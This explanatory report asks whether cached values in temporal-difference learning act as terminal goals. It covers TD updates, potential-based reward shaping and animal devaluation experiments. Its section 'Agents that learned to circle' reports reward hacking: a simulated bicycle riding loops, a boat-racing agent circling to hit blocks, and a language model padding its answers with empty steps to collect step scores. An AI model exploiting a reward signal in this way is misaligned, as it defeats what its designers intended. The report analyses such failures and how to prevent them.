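# Cached values in temporal-difference learning and whether they act as terminal goals

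## Background: reward, predicted reward, means and ends

Temporal-difference learning is a family of methods by which a machine, and perhaps an animal, learns from experience how much reward to expect from each situation and each available action. The learner stores each expectation as a single number, called a cached value. This number guides behaviour but does not record which reward it predicts, so it can continue to do so after that reward is no longer worth having.

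In an experiment that the psychologist C. D. Adams published in 1982, rats pressed a lever for food pellets until they had made 500 rewarded presses. Adams then gave them an aversion to the pellets by injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When he gave them the lever again, disconnected from the dispenser, they pressed about as often as if they had no aversion to the pellets. If anything, according to the *Psychology* chapter of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they pressed more vigorously. Rats that had made only 100 rewarded presses before the injections sharply reduced their pressing.

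The heavily trained rat presumably no longer wants the pellet, since rats that go through this treatment stop eating pellets even when they don't have to press for them. The pressing looks the same whether the rat wants to press, wants to reach the moment just after a press when food used to arrive, or wants nothing and presses from something like a reflex when it sees the lever.

### States, actions and rewards

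*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, defines the basic terms of reinforcement learning, the field to which temporal-difference learning belongs. An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it is in some state, which is whatever it can register about its situation, and it picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each available action in each state. The reward function specifies how much reward each outcome gives. For a chess program, the natural reward function gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position along the way.

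The agent's aim is the total reward over the long run, which the field calls the return. In most settings later rewards count for less, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, says by how much:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

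Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. This has been a flexible working assumption for building machines, but it is harder to apply to a rat. A program's designer writes its reward function where anyone can read it, while an experimenter has to infer a rat's from what the animal eats or refuses. The rat's reward function also changes with the condition of its body. Dolan and Dayan (2013) point out in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that water is worth more to a thirsty animal. A rat's refusal to eat the pellets after the injections is the evidence that the food no longer rewards it.

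### Reward is the score, value is a forecast of the score

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates how value differs from reward with an agent that moves at random over a grid of 25 squares, with γ at 0.9. Every move from square A gives a reward of 10, and every move from square B gives 5. Bumping into the edge gives −1, and all other moves give 0. The value of A is 8.8, below its reward, because the agent lands from A on a square near the edge, where bumps are likely. The value of B is 5.3, above its reward, because the square the agent reaches from B has a positive value. The square between A and B gives no reward of its own, but it has a value of 4.4 because of the squares next to it.

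These are the true values, facts about the grid and the policy. A learning agent does not have them. It has estimates, and when it stores an estimate as a bare number for a state, V(s), or for an action in a state, Q(s,a), that number is a cached value. A cached value can be wrong, and it can have been right once and be wrong now. (How a learner arrives at the number is the subject of the next section.)

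In the *Introduction* to the textbook, Sutton and Barto describe rewards as primary and values as secondary. Values are predictions of reward, so they could not exist without rewards, and an agent estimates them only to collect more reward. Yet Sutton and Barto add that an agent chooses by value, seeking the states of highest value rather than highest reward. Both statements are correct, and together they raise the question of whether cached values act as goals, since a value is a means to reward but is also what the agent uses to choose.

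In chess, capturing pieces usually helps a player win, so a designer might want to build a preference for captures into a program. Sutton and Barto warn against putting this preference in the reward function, because the program might then find ways to take pieces at the cost of losing the game. They recommend putting such knowledge in the program's initial policy or initial values. If captures stop leading to wins, learning can correct an initial value that favors them, because that value is an estimate of winning, but it can't correct a reward for captures, which isn't an estimate of anything.

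### Choosing with and without a model

An agent can use its experience to choose in two broad ways, which Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) illustrate with the journey home from work in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. A commuter who takes the usual route because it has always worked is making a model-free choice. This kind of choice relies on cached values or learned action tendencies, without consulting a model of what leads to what. If the commuter instead remembers that the household needs toilet paper and uses a mental map to plan a route past the shop, the choice is model-based. The agent uses its model to work out the consequences of its actions and weighs them by what the outcomes are worth now.

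A hypothetical maze in Sutton and Barto's *Psychology* chapter illustrates the difference between model-free and model-based learning. A rat turns left or right at the start and then left or right again, and ends in one of four boxes. Left then left yields nothing, left then right yields 4, right then left yields 2, and right then right yields 3. After many runs, a model-free rat has stored a value of 4 for turning left at the start and 3 for turning right, so it turns left. Suppose someone then places the rat directly in the best box, where it finds a reward of 1 instead of 4. A model-based rat can combine this information with its map of the maze, so on its next run it turns right twice and collects 3. The model-free rat still turns left, because its stored value for that first turn is still 4. To lower that value, it has to run the maze, possibly many times, and find the smaller reward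 at the end.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) called this kind of storage "caching" in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. Looking up a stored number takes little time or computation, whereas searching through possible futures is slow and gets slower the further ahead the agent looks. But cached values are, in their phrase, "divorced from the outcomes themselves". A cached value of 4 is the same number whether it stands for food or water, and it does not change when the food goes bad.

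Some model-free agents do not store values, however. The maze rat could use only a policy that links the first junction to "left" and the second to "right", without storing a value for either turn. It would respond just as slowly to the change in the box. So when an animal persists with an action whose outcome has lost its worth, this alone does not show that a stored value causes the persistence.

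### Habitual and goal-directed action

Psychologists drew a similar distinction well before anyone described it in these computational terms. For Dolan and Dayan, a goal-directed action must reflect knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, and the animal must desire the outcome at the moment of choice. A habit, by contrast, forms through past reinforcement, and the animal then performs it regardless of the outcome's current value. By these criteria, Adams's lightly trained rats were acting in a goal-directed way and the heavily trained ones out of habit, though both made the same movement. *Actions and habits* (Dickinson, 1985) concludes more generally that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training behind it.

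"Goal-directed" is narrower here than in ordinary speech because it always refers to a particular outcome. Suppose a rat pressed to hear the click of the dispenser, which it had come to like. If experimenters spoiled the pellets, the rat would press just as much, so they would class its pressing as habitual. But the same pressing might meet both of Dolan and Dayan's criteria if the outcome were taken to be the click. An animal that psychologists class as habitual may therefore have no goal, or a different goal from the one the experimenter had in mind.

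Much of the literature equates habitual with model-free and goal-directed with model-based, but this is a hypothesis. Daw and colleagues proposed it as an account of how the brain divides the work of choosing, and Kool and colleagues say that current theory "posits" it. The hypothesis has much in its favor. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, a 2021 editorial, notes that in accounts of both habits and model-free control, people respond on the basis of past rewards, not current goals or the outcomes they expect.

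Others think model-free learning is a poor match for habits. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that rewards drive model-free learning from beginning to end, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of its outcome. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* defends the view that people do use model-free learning, but concludes that "habits" probably cover several strategies, including running whole sequences of actions as a unit. The objection matters for the question of goals because an agent might pursue a state whose cached value predicts future reward, whereas a bare link between a stimulus and a movement contains nothing to pursue. If habits include both kinds, evidence about them does not automatically apply to cached values.

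### Means and ends

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues for what it leads to. Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* has a homely example in a man called Phil making his breakfast. He walks to the cupboard to get the cereal, and fetches a spoon so as to eat the cereal once it is ready. Each step has its own goal and each goal serves another, until the chain arrives at nourishment. If Phil wants nourishment for the sake of nothing else, it is a terminal goal and the spoon is an instrumental one. (The "terminal state" of the reinforcement learning textbooks is unrelated: it is only the state in which a round of play ends.)

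In an artificial agent, the reward function is at the end of the chain by construction, since what it rewards is valued without reference to anything further. A cached value starts out as instrumental, because the agent formed it as a prediction of reward. Phil could explain what the spoon is for if someone asked, but the stored number includes no such explanation, and an agent that uses only the number can't check whether the purpose still holds. Whether this is enough to turn a means into an end depends partly on what an end is, which philosophers disagree about. The agent's behavior can be tested without settling their dispute.

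This report uses the four marks below as its own test for terminal-like behaviour. They are not an established standard in psychology or philosophy, and another writer might reasonably choose others.

1. The state keeps its pull after devaluation, that is, after the reward it leads to has become worthless. If the agent sought the state only for the sake of that reward, the seeking should stop once the agent has learned that the reward is worthless.
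2. The state supports the learning of new actions. A reflex only repeats an old movement when the old trigger appears, whereas an agent that wants something will pick up a fresh way of getting it.
3. The state is a target of planning. An agent that works out routes to a state from its model of the world is choosing means to that state, and this is the role that ends play in deliberation.
4. The state keeps its pull after repeated experience without reward. A prediction ought to give way when what it predicts keeps failing to arrive, while something valued for its own sake predicts nothing and has nothing to get wrong.

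No single mark is sufficient. A reflex can have the first, as the bare stimulus–movement link shows. A plain instrumental goal can have the second and third. Most people, for example, will learn a new trade and make long plans to get money, but would lose interest in money if it could no longer buy anything.

The fourth mark is especially important because the first alone cannot distinguish a lasting end from an outdated prediction of reward. In Adams's test, the rats had never got a bad pellet after pressing the lever. Any value they had stored for pressing came from a time when it led to reward, and nothing had yet happened at the lever to lower that value. A person who sets out for a shop that closed yesterday is in a similar position, and nobody would conclude that they value going to the shop for its own sake. The test is to have the agent visit the state repeatedly with no reward following.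 The state's true value as a predictor is then zero, and a learner that corrects its estimates should lower the stored value towards zero. If the agent's attraction to the state fades as that value should, the agent was tracking reward all along, but with a delay. If the attraction survived hundreds of unrewarded visits, the agent would be behaving as though its reward function rewarded the state directly.

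Two cautions apply to the fourth mark. First, an agent that never returns to a state cannot learn that the state has become worthless, so a value that persists only through lack of contact does not meet it. Second, terminal goals can also fade, since people tire of things they once enjoyed for their own sake, so fading under repeated disappointment is good evidence of a forecast but not proof of one.

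A state is quasi-terminal if it shows some but not all of the four marks, or shows them only temporarily. The lever pressing of Adams's heavily trained rats shows the first mark, but a mere habit would show it too. His experiment was not designed to test for the other three.

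## How temporal-difference learning stores predictions of reward

A temporal-difference learner revises a cached value every time it moves from one state to the next. When it leaves a state, it has a stored expectation of the reward to come. One step later it has slightly better information, namely the reward it got on that step and the expectation stored for the state it has reached. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the gap between the new information and the old expectation:

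δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left and s′ is the state it has reached. The reward it received on the way is r, the cached values of the two states are V(s) and V(s′), and γ is the discount factor. A positive δ means that things went better than the stored number predicted, and a negative δ means that they went worse. The learner then moves the old value part of the way towards the new information:

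V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "becomes". The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. At α = 1, each update replaces the old estimate completely. At α = 0.01, the learner needs hundreds of visits to form a new estimate, but a run of lucky rewards barely changes the existing one.

The rule works because the return from s equals the next reward plus γ times the return from s′. If every cached value were correct, r + γV(s′) would equal V(s) on average, so the errors would average zero and the values would settle.

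### From the food back to the door

Daw and colleagues illustrate caching with a standard laboratory task, in which a hungry rat presses a lever to release a food pellet and then enters a food magazine to get it. To make the movement of value easier to see, suppose the rat first walks from a door to the lever. Eating the pellet gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives a reward, and the rat makes the same moves on every trial. All cached values start at 0, α is 0.5, and γ is 0.9.

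On trial 1, walking to the lever and pressing it produce no error, because neither gives a reward and every stored value is still 0. Eating the pellet gives an error of 1, so the value of the state "pellet in the magazine" rises to 0.5. The trial ends there, so the learner counts V(s′) as 0 for that last step.

On trial 2, the press still brings no immediate reward, but it now leads to a state with a value of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the value of being at the lever rises to 0.225. The door's value stays at 0 until trial 3, because the lever's value was still 0 when the rat reached it on trial 2.

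| After trial | At the door | At the lever | Pellet in the magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The errors move backwards too. At the food, the error shrinks from 1 on the first trial to about 0.06 on the fifth. At the lever press, it starts at 0, reaches 0.45 on trials 2 and 3, and then declines. The response of dopamine neurons in the midbrain similarly shifts from the reward to the stimuli that predict it. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, report that the TD error captures many aspects of these neurons' brief bursts of activity in animals working for reward. This similarity is part of the case for thinking that animals have cached values.

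On trial 2, the lever's value rose before the rat had eaten that trial's pellet, because the learner updated it from the value stored for the magazine. This is called bootstrapping, which means updating one cached value from another instead of waiting for the reward. A learner could instead wait until the trial ended and move every value towards the return that actually followed. In this example, learning would have been quicker that way, with values of about 0.41 for the door, 0.45 for the lever and 0.50 for the magazine after a single trial.

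Waiting for the full return adds noise, because the return includes the effects of every chance event between the state and the end of the trial. Bootstrapping replaces most of those effects with a single stored prediction. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) describe this as accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance, and they consider bias more dangerous. More data will average out noise, but a learner that relies on wrong values can settle on a poor solution however much data it has. In the rat's case, if the stored value of the magazine were too high, the value of the lever would become too high, and then the value of the door.

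### Values for actions, and values that train a policy

The rat cannot choose an action from state values alone. A high value for "pellet in the magazine" favours pressing the lever only if the rat knows that pressing leads to that state, and that knowledge is part of a model. A model-free learner therefore has to store something about actions as well.

It can store a value for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives the update for the best-known method of this kind, Q-learning:

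Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here a is the action just taken, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest cached value among the actions available in the next state. (A similar algorithm, Sarsa, instead uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.) The agent usually takes the action with the highest cached value in its current state. Daw and colleagues draw a version of the lever task without discounting. In it, pressing the lever has a value of 1, and so does entering the magazine afterwards. Each action has a value of 0 when the rat takes it in the wrong order.

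A table with one entry per state and action is practical only for small problems. In larger ones, a neural network computes the values from the state, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared TD error. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a lagging copy of the network supplies the value of the next state. Each cached value is spread over weights that many states share, so correcting the value of one state can also change the values of others.

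The other option is to store a policy and use the state values only to train it. This is the actor-critic method. The critic learns V(s) by the update given above. The actor holds the policy, which in its simplest form is a preference p(s,a) for each action in each state, and the same TD error adjusts it:

p(s,a) ← p(s,a) + βδ

β is the actor's own learning rate. Suppose that the critic has learned the lever task, so that being at the lever has a value of 0.9. If the rat presses, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 and its preference stays as it was. If it goes to the empty magazine first and the trial ends there, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the rat becomes less likely to do that again.

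The actor needs the advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Schulman and colleagues show that when the critic's values are correct, the TD error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage, meaning that it may be wrong on any single step but is right on average.

The two designs use cached values differently. A Q-learner uses its stored values whenever it chooses an action, and without them it would have no basis for choosing. In an actor-critic agent, only the policy ultimately determines decisions, as Daw and colleagues note in their chapter on the basal ganglia. If someone removed the critic after training and switched off further learning, the agent would behave exactly as before.

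While learning continues, though, the critic's values considerably affect what the actor learns. The formula for δ adds γV(s′) to r, so reaching a highly valued state can strengthen the action that led there even when no reward comes with it. In principle, a cue that only predicts food could therefore train new actions. A later section covers the experiments that test this.

### What the stored number leaves out

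In their chapter, Daw and colleagues divide a model of the world into three parts. Transitions specify which situation each action leads to, outcomes specify what the animal finds there, such as a particular food, and utilities specify how desirable each outcome currently is to the animal. A model-based agent stores all three and combines them when it has to choose. A cached value is the stored result of an earlier combination, without the transitions, outcomes and utilities that produced it.

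In the example, the door's long-run value of 0.81 represents a pellet worth 1 that the rat will eat at the end of three moves. The value would also be 0.81 if the next move led to an 81 per cent chance of the same pellet, or to a drink worth 0.81. The update can't distinguish these cases because it receives only one number for the reward and another for the value of the next state. Reinforcement learning usually discards the identity of the outcome even earlier, because its reward function maps states directly to numbers.

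The stored value also omits the route. If someone blocks the way from the door to the lever, or opens a shortcut to the magazine, the value of the door stays at 0.81 until the rat has walked through the changed chamber, typically several times. The psychologist Edward Tolman studied such changes in mazes.

The third omission is the condition of the body. A rat that learned the task while hungry has a value of 0.9 for being at the lever. If it then eats its fill, the pellet may be worth nothing to it, but the 0.9 remains. This is not inevitable, because a designer can make hunger part of the state, and "at the lever, hungry" and "at the lever, full" then have separate values. The learner would still have to acquire each one by experience, and a rat that had never pressed while full would have no useful number for that case. (The next section looks at what animals do when a reward loses its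 worth in this way.)

These omissions make a cached value look much like a reward. An agent that chooses by stored numbers alone treats a state worth 0.9 in itself the same as a state that leads to something worth 1 on the next step. No behavioural test limited to a single choice could show which kind of state the agent was heading for.

### Why a forecast of reward is not itself a reward

The difference between a reward and a stored prediction of reward appears when the agent can return to the same state. The agent collects a reward again on every visit, but revisiting a state that has only a stored prediction adds no reward, because the prediction is still of the same single reward.

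Suppose a task has two states, S0 and S1. From S0 the agent can only go to S1. From S1 it can go back to S0 or go to a goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. No other move gives a reward, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to finish as soon as possible, so V(S1) = 1 and V(S0) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

In S1, a Q-learner with correct values assigns 1 to finishing and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to going back, so it finishes. S0's high value doesn't change this choice, because going back only delays the reward which that value predicts.

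Now suppose that a designer wants to speed up learning and adds V(s′) to the reward each time the agent arrives in a state s′. This may seem harmless, since the values are correct and measure real progress towards the goal. But an agent in S1 that goes back and forth now collects 0.9 for arriving in S0 and then 1 for arriving in S1, which after one step of discounting counts as 0.9. A lap is therefore worth 1.8, and each further lap counts for 0.81 times the one before. The total for circling forever is

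1.8 + 0.81 × 1.8 + 0.81² × 1.8 + … = 1.8 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.8 / 0.19 ≈ 9.5

Finishing still gives a reward of only 1, since the goal ends the episode and has no further value. The best policy under the new reward function is never to finish. The values were all accurate predictions, but the designer mistakenly rewarded the agent for them each time as if they were outcomes.

*Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) studies agents that learn from values estimated by observation alone. It warns that an agent that directly maximises a learned value can get stuck in a poor area if that value is wrong.

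In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way of adding such hints to the reward without this danger, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer picks any function Φ(s) of the states, called a potential, and adds to the reward on each move

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it under standard conditions, as Wiewiora restates their result. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential, but it gives up the potential of the state it leaves.

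With V as the potential, finishing from S1 now gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Going back to S0 gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, and returning to S1 gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so circling forever is worth −0.19 / (1 − 0.9²) = −1. In the original task, finishing was worth 1 and circling was worth 0. The shaping lowers both values by 1, the potential of the starting state, so finishing is still better by 1.

The general proof uses the same cancellation. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

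[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same cancellation happens between each later pair of neighboring brackets. If the path is infinite and Φ is bounded, discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on the agent's starting state, so it can't make one policy better than another.

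*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that every terminal state must also have a potential of zero. Without this requirement, the designer in the example could give the goal a potential of −2. Finishing from S1 would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 1 = −1.8, and the agent would do better to circle for −1. A correctly defined value is already zero at terminal states, since no reward follows the end of an episode.

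When the potential is the agent's own value function, the shaped reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s). Schulman and colleagues point out that this is the TD error. The actor in the actor-critic method therefore already learns from a signal that uses the forecast as a potential. A valued state attracts the agent, but the agent loses that value when it leaves, so moving in and out of the state brings no lasting gain.

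Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner receiving shaping rewards from a potential Φ makes the same updates at every step as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values, provided both have the same experiences. The two learners also behave identically under nearly all methods of choosing actions, because these methods depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, and Φ(s) raises all of those values equally.

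A potential therefore amounts to an initial prediction, which experience can overwrite. This supports Sutton and Barto's advice to put a chess program's preference for captures in its initial values rather than its reward. No initial values could reproduce the effect of adding V to the reward each time the agent reaches a state, because that added reward would keep influencing behaviour after the initial values no longer mattered.

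The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how soon the agent finds it. Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are too low, the time an agent needs to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

### Agents that learned to circle

The best-known practical case is a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used a form of Sarsa to train an agent to balance and then to ride to a goal. According to later papers on shaping, when they added a reward for progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. A loop like this gives a net gain only if the agent loses less reward riding away from the goal than it gains riding back. As in the two-state example, there was no penalty for going backwards, although here the added reward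 was for progress rather than for a learned value.

DeepMind (2020) describes a similar result in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent also got a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so the best policy was to go round in circles hitting them.

A more recent case comes closer to using a prediction as a reward. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on mathematics problems. They rewarded correct final answers and, in one condition, added a score from a second model after every reasoning step. The second model learned from automatic labels, which in the main experiments counted a step as correct if any of eight attempted continuations from it reached the right answer. Its score was therefore something like a prediction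 of eventual success, and the model being trained received it again at each step.

The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. Before training, it solved 24.9 per cent of the problems in MATH, a standard test set. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6 per cent, but training that also used the step scores lowered it to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data.

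Gao and colleagues then rewarded the model with the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that the intermediate scores cancelled and extra steps could no longer raise the total without limit. Used on its own, this change brought accuracy back up to 30.7 per cent, practically the same as with no step scores. The method is not quite the shaping of Ng and his colleagues, because it subtracts the next step's score from the current one's instead of the reverse. The score of the first step remains after the others cancel, and the model can influence that score by what it writes in that step.

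### When the forecast changes or is wrong

A learner's value estimates change throughout training, so they are not a fixed potential. Adamczyk and colleagues studied agents that shape their reward with their current value estimate, multiplied by a constant η. They proved that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), and that the final Q-values then differ from the original ones only by an amount that is the same for every action in a state, so the best action does not change. With γ at 0.9, the upper limit is only about 0.05. In their tests on 40 Atari games, an η of about 2 worked best overall. The proof does not cover that value for any γ, so only experiments support the method at that strength.

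A wrong value can still mislead an agent that learns from one step at a time. In the two-state task, V(S0) might be 2 instead of 0.9, perhaps because S0 once led to something better, while V(S1) is correctly 1. An actor-critic agent that goes back from S1 to S0 then gets a TD error of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, while finishing gives an error of 0. The actor therefore learns to go back, although this brings no reward and only delays reaching the goal.

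The correction comes one step later, when the agent moves from S0 to S1 and the error is 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. Discounting this error and adding it to the first gives 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19, the same total the detour gave when all the values were correct. The inflated value cancels out, as the shaping theorem requires, but an actor that looks only one step ahead never adds the two errors together. It applies the second error to the move out of S0, which was the only move available there.

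Schulman and colleagues' method, generalized advantage estimation, also counts later errors when updating the actor. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much they count. At λ = 0, the update uses only the immediate error, so mistakes in the critic's values affect it fully. At λ = 1, the update uses the whole return minus V(s), so a wrong value no longer biases it, but it includes all the noise that bootstrapping was meant to avoid. Designers often choose a λ in between.

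In the one-step case, the overvalued state acts like a reward for a while, because it strengthens the move that leads to it even though nothing good follows. But the error of −1.1 also lowers V(S0). With α at 0.5 and V(S1) held at 1, three visits reduce V(S0) from 2 to about 1.04, after which returning to S0 produces a negative error. A true reward at S0 would have strengthened the move as much on the fourth visit as on the first.

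## What happens when the predicted reward loses its worth

A learner that overvalues a state corrects the mistake after a few visits. To see whether a cached value controls an animal's behaviour, an experimenter has to test the animal before this correction happens. Psychologists do this with outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward worthless after training and then test, without delivering any reward, whether the trained behaviour drops.

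### How the test works

In the typical experiment, as Daw and colleagues describe it, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then lowers the value of the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but no pellets come. The experimenter compares how often it presses with how often rats whose pellets kept their value do.

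If the test did deliver pellets, the rat could learn from them. In the lever example from the previous section, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, one worthless pellet would lower the value of the magazine from 1 to 0.5, and the next press would lower the value of the lever from 0.9 to about 0.68. After a few more trials, a rat that relied on cached values would press very little, as would a rat that had foreseen the worthless pellet, and the experimenter could no longer tell them apart.

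Even when the pellets are withheld, the rat learns that pressing brings nothing, and this alone makes it press less over time. The same thing happens to the comparison rats, so the test depends on the difference between the groups. A rat that works out what pressing leads to should press less than the comparison rats from the start, while a rat that presses because of a cached value should press about as much as they do, in which case its pressing shows the first of the four marks.

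### Which actions survive devaluation in rats and mice

Long practice only partly explains why an action survives devaluation. Adams's rats kept pressing a lever after the reward was devalued if they had already made 500 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 100. In other experiments that Daw and colleagues bring together, however, rats could either press a lever or pull a chain, each for a different food, and both actions remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

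An action's position in the sequence also seems to matter. After heavy training on both actions, a rat that keeps pressing the lever for devalued food may still enter the food magazine less often. The evidence for this is thinner. In the main experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was significant only when the analysis pooled the control rats with two groups that had brain lesions, and few other studies report magazine entries after heavy training.

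The basic effect of overtraining has held up in mice. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, then moved them to a schedule on which a press produced the drink only after a varying interval, 30 seconds on average. One group spent two days on this schedule and the other seven. Before one test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had been working for. Before another, it got the other flavour instead, so that it was about equally full both times. The mice with two days of training pressed much less after drinking their own flavour. Those with seven days pressed about the same amount either way.

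In a later test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds without any pressing, but each press restarted the 20-second wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks as a result.

Damage to particular parts of the brain can make animals either sensitive or insensitive to devaluation. The dorsolateral striatum is a region deep in the brain that helps control movement. Daw and colleagues report that rats that lose the dopamine supply to this region learn to press almost normally, but their pressing stays sensitive to devaluation however long they train. After damage to other regions, including the prelimbic part of the prefrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum, even moderately trained rats keep pressing for devalued food. Manusky and colleagues found that silencing the dorsolateral striatum in overtrained mice made them sensitive to devaluation again.

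An overtrained animal therefore still knows what pressing earns, and can use that knowledge if the habit circuit stops working. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that something else has replaced the worthless food as the animal's goal throughout the brain. At most, one part of the brain goes on favouring the lever while another holds the information that the food is bad. Daw and colleagues propose that the system with the less uncertain estimates controls behaviour.

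### When an animal has to taste the food again

An animal that isn't acting from habit can also fail the test because it doesn't yet know that the food has lost its value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe two views of how illness spoils a food. On one view, the rat learns that the food signals coming illness, so a single pairing should reduce its pressing if the rat learns from it. On the other, the pairing leaves a hidden link between the taste and the illness, and the rat discovers its dislike of the food only when it tastes it again. They call this discovery incentive learning.

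Balleine and Dickinson had tested these views in 1991. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then got one injection of lithium chloride, the drug Adams used. Some rats had a chance to drink the solution again before the lever test, and only those rats pressed less. The others pressed as if the solution had not been devalued, although the treatment was enough to make them dislike it the next time they tasted it.

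Robert Rescorla later got a different result. After a food was paired with illness once, his rats reduced the action that had earned it, even though they had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues thought the apparatus might explain the conflict. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to push open a panel to reach the magazine after pressing the lever. Rescorla's chambers did not require this push, so the lever press was the last trained action before the food.

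They tested this idea by making two actions part of a fixed sequence. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to pull a chain and then press a lever for water, or to do so in the opposite order. After 15 sessions with water, the sequence earned sugar solution in one 30-minute session. Half the rats got the injection immediately afterwards, and the rest got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In the next day's test without reward, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often. When the sequence later earned sugar again, these rats began at about the same rate as the comparison group and quickly cut back on both actions. The test without reward is meant to exclude this kind of learning.

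In a second experiment, all the rats got the immediate injection. Half then drank the sugar solution again and half drank water. In the next test, tasting the sugar reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

Balleine and colleagues attribute the difference to two processes. Actions close to the food depend partly on Pavlovian learning, in which a cue near the food gains or loses its power to excite the animal. Actions further away depend on how good or bad the animal has found the food to be. Simple caching would not produce this difference. In the lever example, the cached values of the lever and the magazine would both stay fixed until the rat went to the magazine and found something bad.

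Incentive learning also complicates the contrast between stored values and fresh calculation, because a model-based agent's record of how good each outcome is can be out of date too. A rat that has not tasted the sugar since its illness might correctly work out that pulling the chain leads to sugar, and pull it because it wrongly expects to enjoy the sugar. An experimenter would see the action survive devaluation, but the rat would still be acting for the sake of the sugar.

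This cannot fully explain Adams's result, because the lightly trained rats went through the same devaluation procedure and did press less. But it does mean that an experimenter who finds no drop in pressing must show that the devaluation worked before calling the behaviour a habit. This has become the main point of dispute in research on people.

### People rarely form habits in the laboratory

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the first experiment in which overtraining made people's responses insensitive to devaluation. Participants learned that pressing a key when a particular pattern appeared on screen earned one of two snacks, which they would get at the end. Some trained for one day and others for three. Both groups then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

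Later experimenters could not repeat this result. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported a series of experiments in which overtraining failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation. Two of the experiments used a task very similar to Tricomi's. A multi-laboratory study led by Eva Pool found that one and three days of training had the same effect. Rani Gera and colleagues also found this, and they put their participants in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had, in case the stress of scanning had encouraged habits.

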